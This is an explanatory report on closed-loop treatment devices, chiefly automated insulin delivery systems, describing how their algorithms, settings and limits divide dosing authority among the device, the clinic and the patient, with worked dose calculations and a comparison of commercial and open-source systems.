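# Patient and clinician authority over automated insulin delivery, anesthesia and ventilation

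## What is a closed-loop treatment device, and which decisions can it take over?

A closed-loop treatment device measures a variable in a patient's body, computes a dose from the reading, delivers it without requiring anyone to approve it, and measures again. Some insulin pumps, anesthetic infusion systems and intensive care ventilators work this way. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, calls them "physiologic closed-loop controlled" devices. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers all three kinds, along with systems that adjust blood pressure or body temperature.

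These devices take over decisions that patients, nurses and doctors would otherwise make themselves, often many times a day. Even the most automated devices leave some decisions to people, and which ones varies considerably by device.

### The loop and its parts

A closed loop has four parts. A sensor measures the patient. An algorithm compares the reading with a target value or range and computes a dose. An actuator, such as an infusion pump or the gas blender in a ventilator, delivers the dose. The fourth part is the patient, whose body responds to the dose and changes the next reading. Other things also change the reading, such as a meal, a surgeon's first cut or a second drug, and engineers call these disturbances.

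In open-loop control, a device follows a fixed program that no reading from the patient alters. For example, an insulin pump set to 0.8 units an hour delivers that rate all night, whether the patient's glucose is rising or falling. A program with a different rate for every hour of the day is still open-loop, because glucose readings don't change the rates.

Many machines also contain small feedback loops that regulate only the machine. *The dawn of physiological closed-loop ventilation*, a review, gives the example of a ventilator that holds the oxygen in the inhaled gas at the percentage a clinician has chosen. A ventilator counts as a closed-loop treatment device when it controls a variable in the patient, for example by adjusting that percentage to keep the patient's blood oxygen level steady.

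The clinician sets the oxygen percentage on the first ventilator. On the second, the clinician sets a target blood oxygen level, and the algorithm sets the percentage. Closing the loop moves the human choice from the dose to the target, as it also does with insulin and anesthetics.

Often the sensor cannot measure the variable clinicians care about, so it measures a related one instead. FDA gives the example of a newborn receiving automatically controlled oxygen. Continuous blood sampling may be impossible, so the device uses a pulse oximeter, a light sensor on the skin, to estimate the oxygen saturation of arterial blood. A closed-loop device can hold such an estimate exactly on target while the true value is off target.

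### Insulin and glucose

In type 1 diabetes, the pancreas makes no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so the person has to supply it by injection or pump. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages blood vessels and nerves over years, while too much causes hypoglycemia, or low glucose, which can cause confusion and loss of consciousness within hours. A pump delivers rapid-acting insulin both as a continuous background supply, called basal insulin, and as larger single doses, called boluses, which the person takes for meals or to lower a high reading.

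A continuous glucose monitor, a small sensor under the skin, reports a value every one to five minutes. Clinicians summarize these readings as time in range, the share of the day with sensor glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. *Time in range* sets out the 2019 international consensus, which recommends more than 70% for most people with type 1 or type 2 diabetes, with less than 4% of the day below 70 mg/dL and less than 1% below 54. For frail patients, it recommends only 50% in range but a stricter limit on low readings, with less than 1% of the day below 70. The right glucose level therefore depends partly on how much low glucose would harm the patient, which someone has to judge.

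Automated insulin delivery (AID) systems connect a glucose sensor, an algorithm and an insulin pump. The simplest related systems can only withhold insulin. *Artificial Pancreas*, from the US government's diabetes research institute (NIDDK), explains that they suspend delivery when glucose reaches a low threshold or when the program predicts that it will. Current AID systems can raise or lower the dose. *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes* (Galeano, Catena Mobilia and colleagues, 2026) describes algorithms that change the dose about every five minutes, based mostly on a forecast of glucose 30 to 60 minutes ahead.

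Most of these systems are hybrid closed loops, in which the algorithm handles part of the dosing and the user must announce meals or dose for them. A fully closed loop doesn't require the user to announce meals or activity. Writers disagree about that term, and Lal, Braune and colleagues (2026), in *Fully closed-loop systems*, avoid the dispute by listing the user's remaining tasks at each step of automation. With a suspend system, the user still manages high glucose, meals, exercise and broken equipment. A hybrid system also responds to high glucose, but the user must announce meals and exercise. Once meal announcements are no longer needed, the user still has to manage exercise and changes in insulin sensitivity. The user must deal with equipment failure at every step, including the last, where people otherwise "set and forget" the system for days.

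### Propofol and the ventilator

Propofol is an intravenous drug that produces and maintains unconsciousness during surgery. Too low a dose risks awareness, and too high a dose can lower blood pressure. Anesthesiologists cannot measure unconsciousness directly, so a closed loop for propofol usually relies on the bispectral index (BIS), a number from 0 to 100 that a monitor computes from brain waves. An awake patient scores near 100. *Evolution of Electroencephalogram Signal Analysis Techniques during Anesthesia* reports that patients lose consciousness at about 70 to 80 and that general anesthesia corresponds to 40 to 60. The index is a statistical estimate based on clinical data, and the FDA warns that muscle relaxants, movement and the surgeon's electric cautery can all disturb the brain-wave signal.

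Many operating rooms already have a partly automatic pump for propofol. In target-controlled infusion (TCI), the anesthesiologist chooses a drug concentration, and the pump uses a mathematical model of how the body distributes and clears the drug to reach it. This is an open loop because the pump receives no feedback from the patient. The trial report *Closed-Loop Control Better than Open-Loop Control of Profofol TCI Guided by BIS* describes a system that adds this feedback. It sorts the patient's BIS into levels, assigns each level a propofol concentration, and passes that concentration to the TCI pump. The anesthesiologist now chooses the BIS range, and the algorithm changes the concentration, several times an hour if needed.

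A mechanical ventilator pushes gas into the lungs of a patient who cannot breathe well enough alone. Two readings show how well it is working. Oxygen saturation, measured by a pulse oximeter, is the percentage of the blood's hemoglobin that carries oxygen. Exhaled carbon dioxide, which the ventilator samples at the end of each breath, indicates how well the lungs are clearing waste gas. Staff raise oxygen saturation mainly by increasing the oxygen in the inhaled gas or the positive end-expiratory pressure (PEEP), the pressure that remains in the airway after a breath out and keeps the lungs from collapsing. They lower carbon dioxide by moving more gas per minute, through larger or more frequent breaths. Larger breaths and higher pressures can injure the lung, so staff cannot simply adjust the ventilator until each reading is ideal.

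Clinicians also have to plan for weaning, the gradual return of the work of breathing to the patient. It usually includes a spontaneous breathing trial, during which the machine gives little or no help, and ends with extubation, when staff remove the breathing tube.

### The powers inside "authority"

With such a device, the machine can be in charge of some decisions and the human of others. The human-factors researchers Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed that designers can automate gathering information, analyzing it, selecting an action and carrying it out, each to a different degree. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a 2026 review of robots in clinical care, also covers who sets goals, approves risky actions, overrides the system and remains accountable, because a single "level of autonomy" doesn't show who holds these roles. For the devices in this report, most of the authority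 lies in six powers: choosing the target, choosing the dose, capping the dose, refusing a dose, switching modes, and stopping treatment.

A person usually sets the device's target. One common definition, in *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices*, describes closed-loop devices as working toward a response "set by the user". But Galeano and colleagues report that some insulin systems have a fixed glucose target. In those systems, the manufacturer has chosen the target for everybody. Other systems offer a choice, and targets across the available systems range from 87 to 180 mg/dL.

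People call a device automatic when it chooses the dose, but it may do so only some of the time. A hybrid insulin system, for example, computes the basal dose overnight but leaves the breakfast bolus to the user. Whoever or whatever chooses the dose may also be subject to limits, generally set by people who are not present when the limits take effect. A limit may be a maximum bolus or, on a ventilator, a minimum oxygen concentration. FDA gives the example of a gas controller that should never deliver less than 21% oxygen, the proportion in room air.

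Devices that control dosing differ in when a clinician can refuse a dose. *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems*, a review of machines that infuse drugs to raise blood pressure, describes designs ranging from software that only advises, through systems that wait for a clinician to confirm, to controllers that act alone but have an emergency override. A clinician can reject a dose before the patient gets any of it if the system waits for confirmation, but can only interrupt or correct what an autonomous controller is already doing. A device can also block a dose that a person programmed, as when a suspend pump cuts off basal insulin at a low glucose reading.

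Switching modes means moving between automated mode, in which the algorithm sets the dose, and manual mode, in which a person or a fixed program does. Either a person or the device can start the switch. When the device switches because of a fault, it enters a fallback mode. In FDA's example, a sensor comes loose while a pump is infusing a drug, and the pump alerts the user and continues at a predetermined rate, which turns the closed loop into an open one. Somebody must have chosen that rate, possibly long before anyone knew what state the patient would be in when the sensor failed.

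Treatment continues when a device leaves automated mode. An insulin pump in manual mode still delivers basal insulin, and a ventilator in a conventional mode still ventilates. To stop treatment, the wearer takes off the pump or the clinical team takes out the breathing tube, and on most devices that step is left entirely to people.

These powers can be split among several parties within one machine. Botta, Tsonas and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Automated Closed-loop ventilation versus convenTional VEntilation on duration and quality*, describe the protocol for a trial of INTELLiVENT-ASV, an automated mode on ventilators from the Swiss company Hamilton Medical. The clinician enters the patient's sex, height and any special condition such as brain injury, and adjusts the target zones for oxygen saturation and exhaled carbon dioxide. The machine sets the volume of gas per minute, the PEEP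 and the oxygen within those zones. An optional function automates weaning, and the protocol advises staff to turn it on for every patient. Another function runs spontaneous breathing trials automatically, and clinicians can choose whether to use it. Staff alone decide on extubation, using criteria that include whether the patient is awake, cooperative and able to cough. They may also change the settings at any time if they are worried about safety.

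A sedated patient holds none of these powers, while an insulin user at home may hold nearly all those that the algorithm and the manufacturer do not. The technical design of the loop is much the same in both cases, and the difference comes from whether the patient is awake and able to act.

### Why delay makes control hard

A thermostat can be crude because a room that gets too warm cools down again with little harm. Automated insulin delivery has less room for error. Rapid-acting insulin reaches its peak level in the blood half an hour to two hours after delivery and keeps working for three to five hours, according to *Coming of age*, a review of the artificial pancreas. The sensor also lags, though this is a smaller obstacle than the slow insulin. It measures glucose in the fluid between cells, which trails blood glucose by 5 to 15 minutes according to that review and by 3 to 12 minutes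 according to a 2026 review, *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*.

Take a person whose glucose is 200 mg/dL and whose target is 110. One unit of insulin lowers this person's glucose by 40 mg/dL, a figure that clinicians call the insulin sensitivity factor. The correction dose is the distance to the target divided by the sensitivity:

(200 − 110) / 40 = 2.25 units

Now suppose the person took a bolus earlier and 1.5 units of it have yet to act. This remainder is the insulin on board. It will lower glucose by 60 mg/dL with no further help, so the right dose is smaller:

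2.25 − 1.5 = 0.75 units

If the person takes the full 2.25 units anyway, 3.75 units are at work, enough to lower glucose by 150 mg/dL. With no food to offset them, glucose will fall toward 50, below both limits for low readings. Clinicians call this error insulin stacking. An algorithm that ran every five minutes without accounting for past doses would order another 2.25 units at each reading, because glucose would still be near 200. After half an hour it would have delivered six doses, or 13.5 units, to a person who needed 2.25 at most.

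Insulin on board is an estimate, because no sensor in these systems measures it. *Novel Bluetooth-Enabled Tubeless Insulin Pump* describes a pump that calculates it as a linear decline, so with a four-hour setting, 5 units of a 10-unit bolus remain on board after two hours. Other calculators use curves. In the model of *An Improved PID Algorithm Based on Insulin-on-Board Estimate for Blood Glucose Control*, insulin passes through two compartments in turn, and the amount left from a dose D after time t is D(1 + kt)e^(−kt), where k is a rate that clinicians fit to the patient. This curve is nearly flat at first, which suits a drug that takes time to start working.

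Whoever enters the duration of insulin action therefore indirectly influences every later dose. Under the straight-line rule, the 1.5 units in the example could be what is left of a 3-unit bolus from two hours ago, with the duration set to four hours. With a three-hour setting, the calculator counts only 1 unit on board and recommends 1.25 units. If the insulin actually lasts four hours, the person ends up near 90 mg/dL instead of 110. With a two-hour setting, the calculator counts no insulin on board and recommends the full 2.25 units, which again takes the person down to 50 mg/dL.

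Meals add another term to the calculation. *AIDCare*, a prototype diabetes program from 2026, computes a mealtime dose by dividing the grams of carbohydrate by the number of grams that one unit of insulin covers, adding the correction and subtracting the insulin on board. If the person in the example also wants to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate, and one unit covers 10 grams, the result is 6 + 2.25 − 1.5 = 6.75 units. The program then limits the dose to between zero and a set maximum, so a maximum of 5 units would reduce this dose to 5. *AIDCare* is a calculator under clinical supervision, not a closed loop, but it illustrates the division of authority. Clinicians lock the carbohydrate ratio and the sensitivity, while the patient confirms the carbohydrate count.

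The dose has a floor of zero because a pump cannot take insulin back. If the person above had 3 units on board, the formula would give −0.75. An automated system could only cut the basal supply and wait, and the person might have to eat sugar. It is therefore reasonable for an algorithm to be slower to add insulin than to withhold it.

Users of hybrid systems have to enter their meals because a sensor detects food only after glucose has begun to rise, and insulin delivered at that point peaks too late. The user knows about the meal before eating it. *Closed-loop for type 1 diabetes*, an introduction for general doctors, gives the slow action of insulin as the reason for leaving mealtime boluses to the user. *Coming of age* reports that closed loops improve glucose more overnight, when users are not eating or exercising, than during the day.

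Anesthesia controllers face the same problem, but with shorter delays. A propofol controller described in *Robotic Anesthesia* allows for both the time the monitor takes to sense and average BIS and the time between a change in the infusion and the drug's peak effect. Some of this delay is deliberate. The BIS-guided TCI system above collects a value every 5 seconds but acts on three-minute averages so that a burst of interference does not change the dose. As a result, it can also take up to three minutes to respond to a real change in the patient.

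### How long a person has to respond

How quickly the drug and the body respond determines whether a human override is useful. Under anesthesia, an override has to come within seconds to minutes. A patient who stops breathing or whose blood pressure collapses needs help at once, so hospitals keep a clinician beside the patient. *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure*, a 2026 review of a related technology, assumes that staff will be immediately available to take over when the system plainly fails, and also when they judge it necessary because the controller is running normally but the blood pressure stays off its goal.

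With insulin, the window for correcting an error is minutes to hours. An excess dose acts mostly over the next hour or two, so the person has time to eat something if they notice. Harm develops more slowly when a pump stops delivering, because the last insulin takes several hours to wear off. The longer window has to make up for a weaker safeguard, since the person supervising the device is usually the patient, who may be asleep, driving or a young child.

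Ventilation involves both timescales. A disconnected tube becomes an emergency within minutes or less, while weaning takes hours or days. In the conventional arm of the trial that Botta and colleagues planned, staff check three times a day whether a patient on fully controlled breaths can take over some of the effort.

A hospital stay can also change who is able to respond. *An international position statement on practical approaches for inpatient continuous glucose monitoring* (Olsen, Spanakis and colleagues, 2026) recommends that patients who can safely manage their own automated insulin system keep using it on the ward, and that staff reassess this ability at every contact. Outside anesthesia, one reason it gives for not continuing is that the patient's consciousness is too impaired for them to take part in diabetes care.

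## How much does each insulin system let the user and the clinic decide?

The insulin systems on sale in 2026 divide dosing decisions very differently. With a t:slim X2 pump, the clinic programs the basal rates, the algorithm adjusts them, and the user can change the size of any bolus the pump suggests. The iLet doesn't let anyone program a basal rate or order a bolus by hand. The MiniMed 780G falls between the two, since its users enter their meals and choose whether to take the suggested dose but can't change its size.

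A July 2026 chart from ADCES, a US association of diabetes educators, compares five systems. MiniMed, formerly Medtronic's diabetes business, makes the 780G. Tandem Diabetes Care makes Control-IQ+, an algorithm that runs on its t:slim X2 and Mobi pumps. The other three are Insulet's Omnipod 5, a pump without tubing; Sequel Med Tech's twiist, whose algorithm grew out of the open-source project Loop; and Beta Bionics' iLet. A sixth system, CamAPS FX, is a phone app from the University of Cambridge that has been sold in Europe since 2020. FDA cleared the app in May 2024, but as of April 2026 no pump cleared in the United States worked with it, according to Close Concerns' *Tandem’s Control-IQ+ becomes the first approved FDA-cleared AID system*. Some people also build their own system from free software, usually with a commercial pump and sensor.

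### Three kinds of controller

Manufacturers don't publish their controllers in full, so the formulas here show the general type and not any company's exact code.

A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller reacts to what glucose is doing now and what it has done so far. With e for the gap between glucose and target, and B for the usual basal rate, it sets

insulin rate = B + K_P·e + K_I·(sum of past e) + K_D·(rate of change of glucose)

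The three K values set how strongly each part counts. For a person with a basal rate of 1 unit an hour, a glucose of 160 mg/dL and a target of 110, a K_P of 0.01 means the gap of 50 adds 0.5 units an hour. If glucose is also rising by 2 mg/dL a minute and K_D is 0.2, the trend adds another 0.4, for a rate of 1.9 units an hour before the sum of past gaps is included. If glucose is falling at the same speed, the trend subtracts 0.4 and the rate is 1.1. Designers of insulin controllers usually add a term that lowers the rate when a lot of earlier insulin is still active. The 780G's automated basal delivery was developed from a controller of this kind.

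A model-predictive controller (MPC) forecasts glucose for several possible series of doses and picks the best series. A simple version chooses the doses u₁, u₂, … that minimize

Σ(forecast glucose − target)² + λ·Σ(dose − usual basal dose)²

The first sum penalizes glucose that misses the target. The second penalizes doses that differ from the usual ones, so a larger λ makes the controller more conservative. The pump delivers only the first dose of the series, and the controller recalculates at the next reading. Omnipod 5 and CamAPS FX use this method. Writers often put Control-IQ in the same class, although its published rules look more like thresholds applied to a forecast. Loop also works from a forecast but uses a simpler rule to turn it into a dose.

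An adaptive controller changes its own settings as it collects data. In the simplest form,

new setting = old setting + a·(observed need − old setting)

where a is a number between 0 and 1 that fixes the speed of learning. If the controller has been giving 6 units for breakfast, recent breakfasts needed 8, and a is 0.25, the next breakfast gets 6.5. Adaptation can sit on top of either of the other methods, and most current systems include some. It also matters for authority, because a setting that the controller learns is one that the clinic no longer programs.

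### Systems that adjust the clinic's basal rates

Before Control-IQ+ can run, the user must enter a basal profile, a carbohydrate ratio and an insulin sensitivity factor (which pump makers usually call the correction factor), according to the patient publication diaTribe. Every five minutes, the algorithm forecasts glucose 30 minutes ahead. It keeps the programmed basal rate if the forecast is between 112.5 and 160 mg/dL, raises the rate if the forecast is above that range and lowers it if the forecast is below. It stops basal delivery if the forecast is below 70 mg/dL.

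When it forecasts glucose above 180 mg/dL, the pump can also give a bolus automatically, at most once an hour. It delivers 60% of the correction needed to reach 110 mg/dL. With a forecast of 200, a correction factor of 40 and no insulin on board, the full correction is 2.25 units and the pump gives 1.35. If the clinic strengthens the correction factor to 30, the pump gives 1.8 units for the same forecast. According to Tandem Diabetes Care's quick reference for the earlier Control-IQ, the pump gives no automatic bolus within 60 minutes of a bolus that it has delivered or the user has canceled, so canceling an automatic bolus also delays the next one.

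The correction factor also affects basal delivery, because a stronger one lets the algorithm raise the basal rate more. Tandem Diabetes Care's *How to Make Control IQ Adjustments* (2026) therefore advises clinicians who are unsure what to change to start with the correction factor. The other two adjustable settings it lists are the basal rate and the carbohydrate ratio.

Tandem fixes the target ranges. Neither the user nor the clinic can change them, but the user can switch between them. Sleep Activity narrows the range to 112.5–120 mg/dL and turns off automatic boluses, so the pump adjusts only basal insulin to reach it. Exercise Activity raises the range to 140–160 mg/dL, and the earlier Control-IQ could still give its hourly automatic bolus in that mode. Control-IQ+ gives users more direct control by letting them set a temporary basal rate for exercise, stress or illness while the automation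 stays on. Under the earlier version, they had to turn the automation off first (Close Concerns, *Tandem’s Control-IQ+ receives CE-Mark for T2D as well as T1D during pregnancy*).

Tandem users keep full control of the boluses they request. They can raise or lower the suggested amount, give an extra correction, or spread a bolus over up to eight hours for a meal that digests slowly. ADCES advises against overriding the suggestion in most cases, because the calculator has already subtracted the extra insulin the algorithm gave in the background. A correction added out of habit can lead to insulin stacking.

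Twiist also adjusts basal rates that the clinic has programmed, but it forecasts six hours ahead and lets the user or clinic choose the target. They can set a "correction range" anywhere between 87 and 180 mg/dL, with different ranges for different times of day, and the algorithm aims for the middle of the current range. It lowers glucose by raising basal delivery, up to a maximum rate that the clinic also programs, and gives no automatic boluses.

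That maximum limits how quickly the pump can deliver extra insulin. Suppose the algorithm calculates that a person with a basal rate of 1 unit an hour needs an extra 2.25 units. ADCES relays a recommendation to set the maximum at five times the highest basal rate, or 5 units an hour in this case. The pump can then deliver the extra insulin in about 34 minutes. With a maximum of 2 units an hour, it would need two and a quarter hours, and would fall further behind if the person had just eaten. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, reports that clinicians who know the system see high glucose come down quickly after they raise the limit, even in users who rarely take a bolus.

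Twiist accepts more information about food than the other commercial systems. The user can mark a meal as fast (a lollipop, 30 minutes), medium (a taco, three hours) or slow (a pizza, five hours) to absorb, or enter any time up to eight hours. Someone who doses late can change the recorded time of the meal. A pre-meal setting lowers the target range for up to an hour before eating, and a workout setting accepts any range between 87 and 250 mg/dL. As with the Tandem pumps, the user can change a suggested bolus or give another.

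### Systems that work out their own basal rates

The 780G does not use the basal rates that a clinic programs while its automated mode, SmartGuard, is running. It calculates a starting rate from the person's total daily insulin, updates that total every midnight, and adjusts delivery every five minutes. The pump first needs 48 hours in manual mode, counted from the first midnight, to collect initial data. It uses the programmed basal rates during that time and whenever SmartGuard is off. When someone opens the menus for basal patterns, maximum basal rate or maximum bolus, the pump shows a notice that these settings do not affect SmartGuard, according to device documents held by the FDA. The algorithm sets its own maximum rate, so a clinician can't use the pump's maximum settings to limit a patient's dose in SmartGuard.

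Three other settings do affect dosing. The carbohydrate ratio determines meal boluses. The target, which the user can set to 100, 110 or 120 mg/dL for the whole day, determines basal delivery. Active insulin time, the pump's name for the duration of insulin action, affects how readily the algorithm gives more insulin. For adults, MiniMed's *Entering recommended SmartGuard™ settings* recommends a target of 100 and an active insulin time of two hours. On an ordinary bolus calculator, a setting that short would make insulin stacking more likely, but MiniMed says this system uses the number differently. In practice, it controls how aggressively the system doses, and two hours is the most aggressive setting. For children under 15, the company suggests a target of 110, which can be lowered to 100 if lows are not a concern.

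SmartGuard also gives correction boluses automatically, as often as every five minutes, when glucose is above 120 mg/dL. The user can turn this function off. For meals, the user enters grams of carbohydrate and the pump displays a dose. Medtronic's *MiniMed 780G system user guide* states that the user cannot modify this amount in SmartGuard. The user can decline the bolus or stop it partway. The algorithm reduces the bolus, sometimes to zero, if it predicts low glucose after the meal, and adds a correction if glucose is high and little insulin is on board. The user can also request a correction without a meal, but the pump gives insulin only if it calculates that a correction is due.

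Medtronic probably removed the edit because the pump makes small corrections all day, which leaves the user with a poor idea of how much insulin is already at work. But the user may know things that the pump can't measure, so the 780G offers a temporary target of 150 mg/dL, lasting from 30 minutes to 24 hours. This target lowers basal delivery and stops automatic corrections. Users usually set it for exercise. Medtronic also tells them to set it for up to eight hours after taking acetaminophen (paracetamol), which can make the sensor read too high and cause the pump to give too much insulin. The same algorithm runs in the MiniMed Flex, a smaller pump controlled from a phone. MiniMed (2026) announced the Flex's FDA clearance in March.

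Omnipod 5 also calculates its basal rate from total daily insulin, and updates it each time the user puts on a new pump, or "Pod". Every five minutes it adjusts the rate using a forecast 60 minutes ahead. It gives no automatic boluses, but it can raise basal delivery to up to four times the calculated rate.

The target glucose is the only setting that changes the Omnipod 5's automated delivery. A software update that FDA cleared in December 2025 added a target of 100 mg/dL, and Patient Care Online's *FDA Clears Omnipod 5 Algorithm Updates, Adding 100 mg/dL Target Glucose Option* lists six options, from 100 to 150 in steps of ten. The user can schedule different targets through the day. The clinic still programs a carbohydrate ratio, a correction factor and an active insulin time, but these affect only the calculator that suggests boluses. If a patient's glucose runs high every night, strengthening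 the correction factor will do nothing while the patient sleeps, although the same change would help on a Tandem pump.

Omnipod users can change the bolus the calculator suggests and can take extra corrections. When the user includes the sensor reading, the calculator also accounts for whether glucose is rising or falling. For exercise, the Activity feature raises the glucose target to 150 and cuts dosing by about half for one to 24 hours.

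CamAPS FX starts with the person's body weight and total daily insulin, then adapts to their needs over time, including how those needs vary with the time of day. The default target is 105 mg/dL, and the user can set it anywhere from about 80 to 198, with different values for different hours. This is the widest everyday range of any commercial system covered here. The app adjusts background insulin automatically but leaves meal boluses to the user, who can edit the dose the calculator proposes. The user can also temporarily turn on "Boost" to get more insulin, for instance during an illness, or "Ease-off" to get less, for instance during exercise, without specifying a dose.

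### The iLet

The iLet removes nearly all of these settings. The clinic or user enters the user's body weight, and the pump begins dosing. According to Beta Bionics' *iLet Bionic Pancreas System* (2024), a guide for clinicians, the software neither requires nor accepts basal rates, carbohydrate ratios or sensitivity factors. Afterwards, people can change only the glucose target, which can be "Lower", "Usual" or "Higher" (110, 120 or 130 mg/dL). They can set a second target, called the sleep target, for any part of the day.

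Three algorithms run in parallel. The basal algorithm stores a learned dose for each of the 288 five-minute steps in a day and adjusts it for current glucose and its trend. The bolus algorithm, a model-predictive controller, adds corrections when glucose is well above target or rising fast. It estimates insulin on board using a peak time in the blood of 65 minutes after delivery, which nobody can change. The third algorithm handles meals.

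Instead of counting grams of carbohydrate, iLet users announce breakfast, lunch or dinner and describe its carbohydrate content as "Usual for me", "More" or "Less". "More" gives one and a half times the usual dose, and "Less" gives half. For each of the three meals, the software gradually adjusts the usual dose, given at the start of the meal, toward 75% of the insulin the person needed in the four hours after earlier ones. If past lunches needed 8 units, including later corrections, the dose at the start of lunch moves toward 6. The correction algorithm supplies the rest if glucose levels require it.

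Beta Bionics has also fixed the limits on insulin delivery. Basal and correction insulin together can't exceed 3 units in any five-minute step while the sensor is working. The basal rate can't exceed 0.045 units an hour per kilogram of body weight, or 2.7 units an hour for someone who weighs 60 kg, and a meal dose can't exceed 24 units. Weight-based limits hold even if the software learns that the person needs more, so entering a weight that is far too low can leave someone short of insulin indefinitely.

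The iLet's design spares people a lot of arithmetic and prevents harm from a wrong carbohydrate ratio, because it doesn't use one. It also leaves people with few ways to act on what they know. When an illness or a steroid drug suddenly raises insulin needs, the software may take 24 to 48 hours to adapt, while on another pump the patient or clinic could enter stronger settings the same day. A person who wants an average glucose well below what the iLet aims for can only choose "Lower". Beta Bionics estimates that moving the target by one position changes average glucose by about 7 mg/dL, and it warns that some people who start with tight control see their averages rise.

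The company doesn't routinely tell users what the three positions mean in mg/dL. It argues that the number would be of no use to them because average glucose nearly always ends up above the target. The point about averages is reasonable, but as a result many users choose among three labels without knowing what glucose level each one targets.

### Open-source systems

People with diabetes and their families wrote Loop, AndroidAPS and related programs, partly because they did not want to wait for companies to sell automated systems. The user installs or compiles the software, connects it to a compatible pump and sensor, and enters all the settings. The FDA has not cleared these home-built versions, but it cleared a version of Loop prepared by the nonprofit Tidepool. The twiist system uses that version.

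In the family of algorithms that began with OpenAPS, the core calculation is open to inspection. The software applies the ordinary correction formula to the glucose it forecasts instead of the current reading. If the result is 2 units, one common option has the pump give half at once as a very small bolus and recalculate five minutes later. The user can turn this option off, so that the software adjusts only basal rates, and can also limit the total insulin on board that the algorithm may build up.

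Users of the home-built version of Loop have a similar choice. They can let it give part of each recommended correction as an automatic bolus, which twiist users can't do. The home-built version also has overrides that scale all the insulin settings by a percentage. An override of 75% cuts the basal rate by a quarter and adjusts the carbohydrate ratio and sensitivity factor so that doses calculated from them are also a quarter smaller.

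Users of open-source systems can even edit the code, including the safety limits. The projects therefore rely on instruction and on steps that users must complete first. AndroidAPS, for example, unlocks automated dosing only after the user completes a series of learning objectives. This protects against ignorance better than against bad judgment, and nobody has to approve what the user does afterward. A clinician can advise on the settings but usually didn't prescribe the software and may never have used it.

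### The systems side by side

In this comparison, the dosing rules for the five systems sold in the United States come from ADCES. The Medtronic and Beta Bionics guides confirm the entries for the 780G and the iLet.

| System | Basal insulin | Automatic boluses | Target (mg/dL) | Settings that change automated dosing | Changing or adding a bolus | Exercise feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMed 780G | Calculated from daily insulin | Yes, up to every 5 minutes; user can turn them off | 100, 110 or 120 | Target, active insulin time | User can't change the amount; extra correction only if the pump calculates one | Target of 150, no automatic boluses |
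| t:slim X2 and Mobi (Control-IQ+) | Clinic's rates, adjusted on a 30-minute forecast | Yes, up to once an hour | Fixed range, 112.5–160 | Basal rates, correction factor | User can do both | Range of 140–160; temporary basal rate |
| Omnipod 5 | Calculated from daily insulin, adjusted on a 60-minute forecast | No | 100 to 150 in steps of 10 | Target | User can do both | Target of 150, doses cut by about half |
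| twiist | Clinic's rates, adjusted on a 6-hour forecast | No | Any range within 87–180 | Basal rates, maximum basal rate, sensitivity factor, target range | User can do both | Any range within 87–250 |
| iLet | Learned, starting from body weight | Yes, all corrections | 110, 120 or 130 | Target | User can do neither | Pause or disconnect |
| CamAPS FX | Learned, starting from weight and daily insulin | No | About 80 to 198 | Target | User can do both | "Ease-off" mode |
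| Open-source systems | User's rates, adjusted on a forecast | Optional | User's choice | Nearly everything, including the code | User can do both | Temporary targets, percentage overrides |

### A high reading, a meal and a walk

Take the person from the earlier examples, for whom one unit of insulin covers 10 grams of carbohydrate or lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL. This person has a glucose of 220 mg/dL and no insulin on board, is about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate, and plans a long walk afterwards. With a target of 110, the usual calculation gives

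60 / 10 + (220 − 110) / 40 = 6 + 2.75 = 8.75 units

Walking makes the body use more glucose and respond more strongly to insulin, so the person wants about a quarter less, or roughly 6.5 units.

On a t:slim X2 or Mobi, the person enters 6.5 and turns on Exercise Activity. They may also set a lower temporary basal rate. The pump can't give an automatic bolus for the next hour. After that, if the algorithm predicts glucose above 180, the pump may deliver some of the insulin the person left out.

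The user can also enter a 6.5-unit bolus on Omnipod 5, and the Activity feature then lowers background insulin delivery during the walk. On CamAPS FX, the user edits the bolus and turns on "Ease-off".

Twiist also accepts the smaller bolus, but its long forecast can work against the reduction. The algorithm has no information about the walk, so when the person leaves out 2.25 units, it predicts that glucose will settle near 200 mg/dL, 90 above the target. If the target stays at 110, it will try to deliver the missing 2.25 units as extra basal insulin. Setting a workout range centered on 150 reduces the calculated shortfall to 1.25 units, and a range centered on 200 removes it. Raising the target also changes the doses after the bolus, so a person who only reduces the bolus may find that the algorithm replaces the omitted insulin during the walk.

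A home-built Loop system can reduce both the suggested bolus and basal delivery with a single override. An override of 75% lowers the suggested bolus from 8.75 to about 6.6 units and cuts basal delivery by a quarter while the override lasts.

The 780G aims its correction boluses at 120 mg/dL and uses its own estimate of the person's sensitivity. If it arrived at the same sensitivity of 40, it would suggest 8.5 units. The person can't type in 6.5, but they can start the bolus and stop it when about 6.5 units have gone in. They can also enter 40 grams of carbohydrate instead of 60, which produces 6.5 units but gives the algorithm a false record of the meal. For people who don't know how much they will eat, MiniMed's *Bolusing in SmartGuard™ technology* (2026) recommends a method that keeps the record accurate. They dose first for the amount they are sure of, then enter the remaining carbohydrate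 as they eat it. For the walk, the system offers a temporary target of 150, but Medtronic suggests starting it one to two hours before exercise, and a person who decides at the table to go for a walk has missed most of that time.

The iLet lets the person decide the least. Suppose they usually eat 60 grams at dinner and the software has learned to give 4.5 units for it. The meal dose doesn't depend on current glucose, and the correction algorithm handles the reading of 220 separately, whether the person wants that or not. The iLet has no exercise setting. According to Beta Bionics' *iLet Bionic Pancreas System User Guide* (2025), the person can either stay connected and carry fast-acting sugar, or disconnect up to 30 minutes before exercise and pause delivery. Disconnecting stops all insulin, whereas the other systems would only reduce it, and ADCES's *PANTHERTOOL for Automated Insulin Delivery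 System* advises against staying disconnected for more than an hour. Disconnecting also can't remove insulin that the pump has already delivered for the meal.

The person could announce the dinner as "Less" and receive 2.25 units. Beta Bionics tells users not to announce a smaller meal to get less insulin, because glucose will run high and the software may learn to give too much next time. The software wouldn't learn from this dinner, because it doesn't learn from meals announced when glucose is more than 80 mg/dL above target (above 200 mg/dL with the target at "Usual"). But a user could hardly be expected to know that, because the rule is in the guide for clinicians and the user would need to know the numerical target to apply it.

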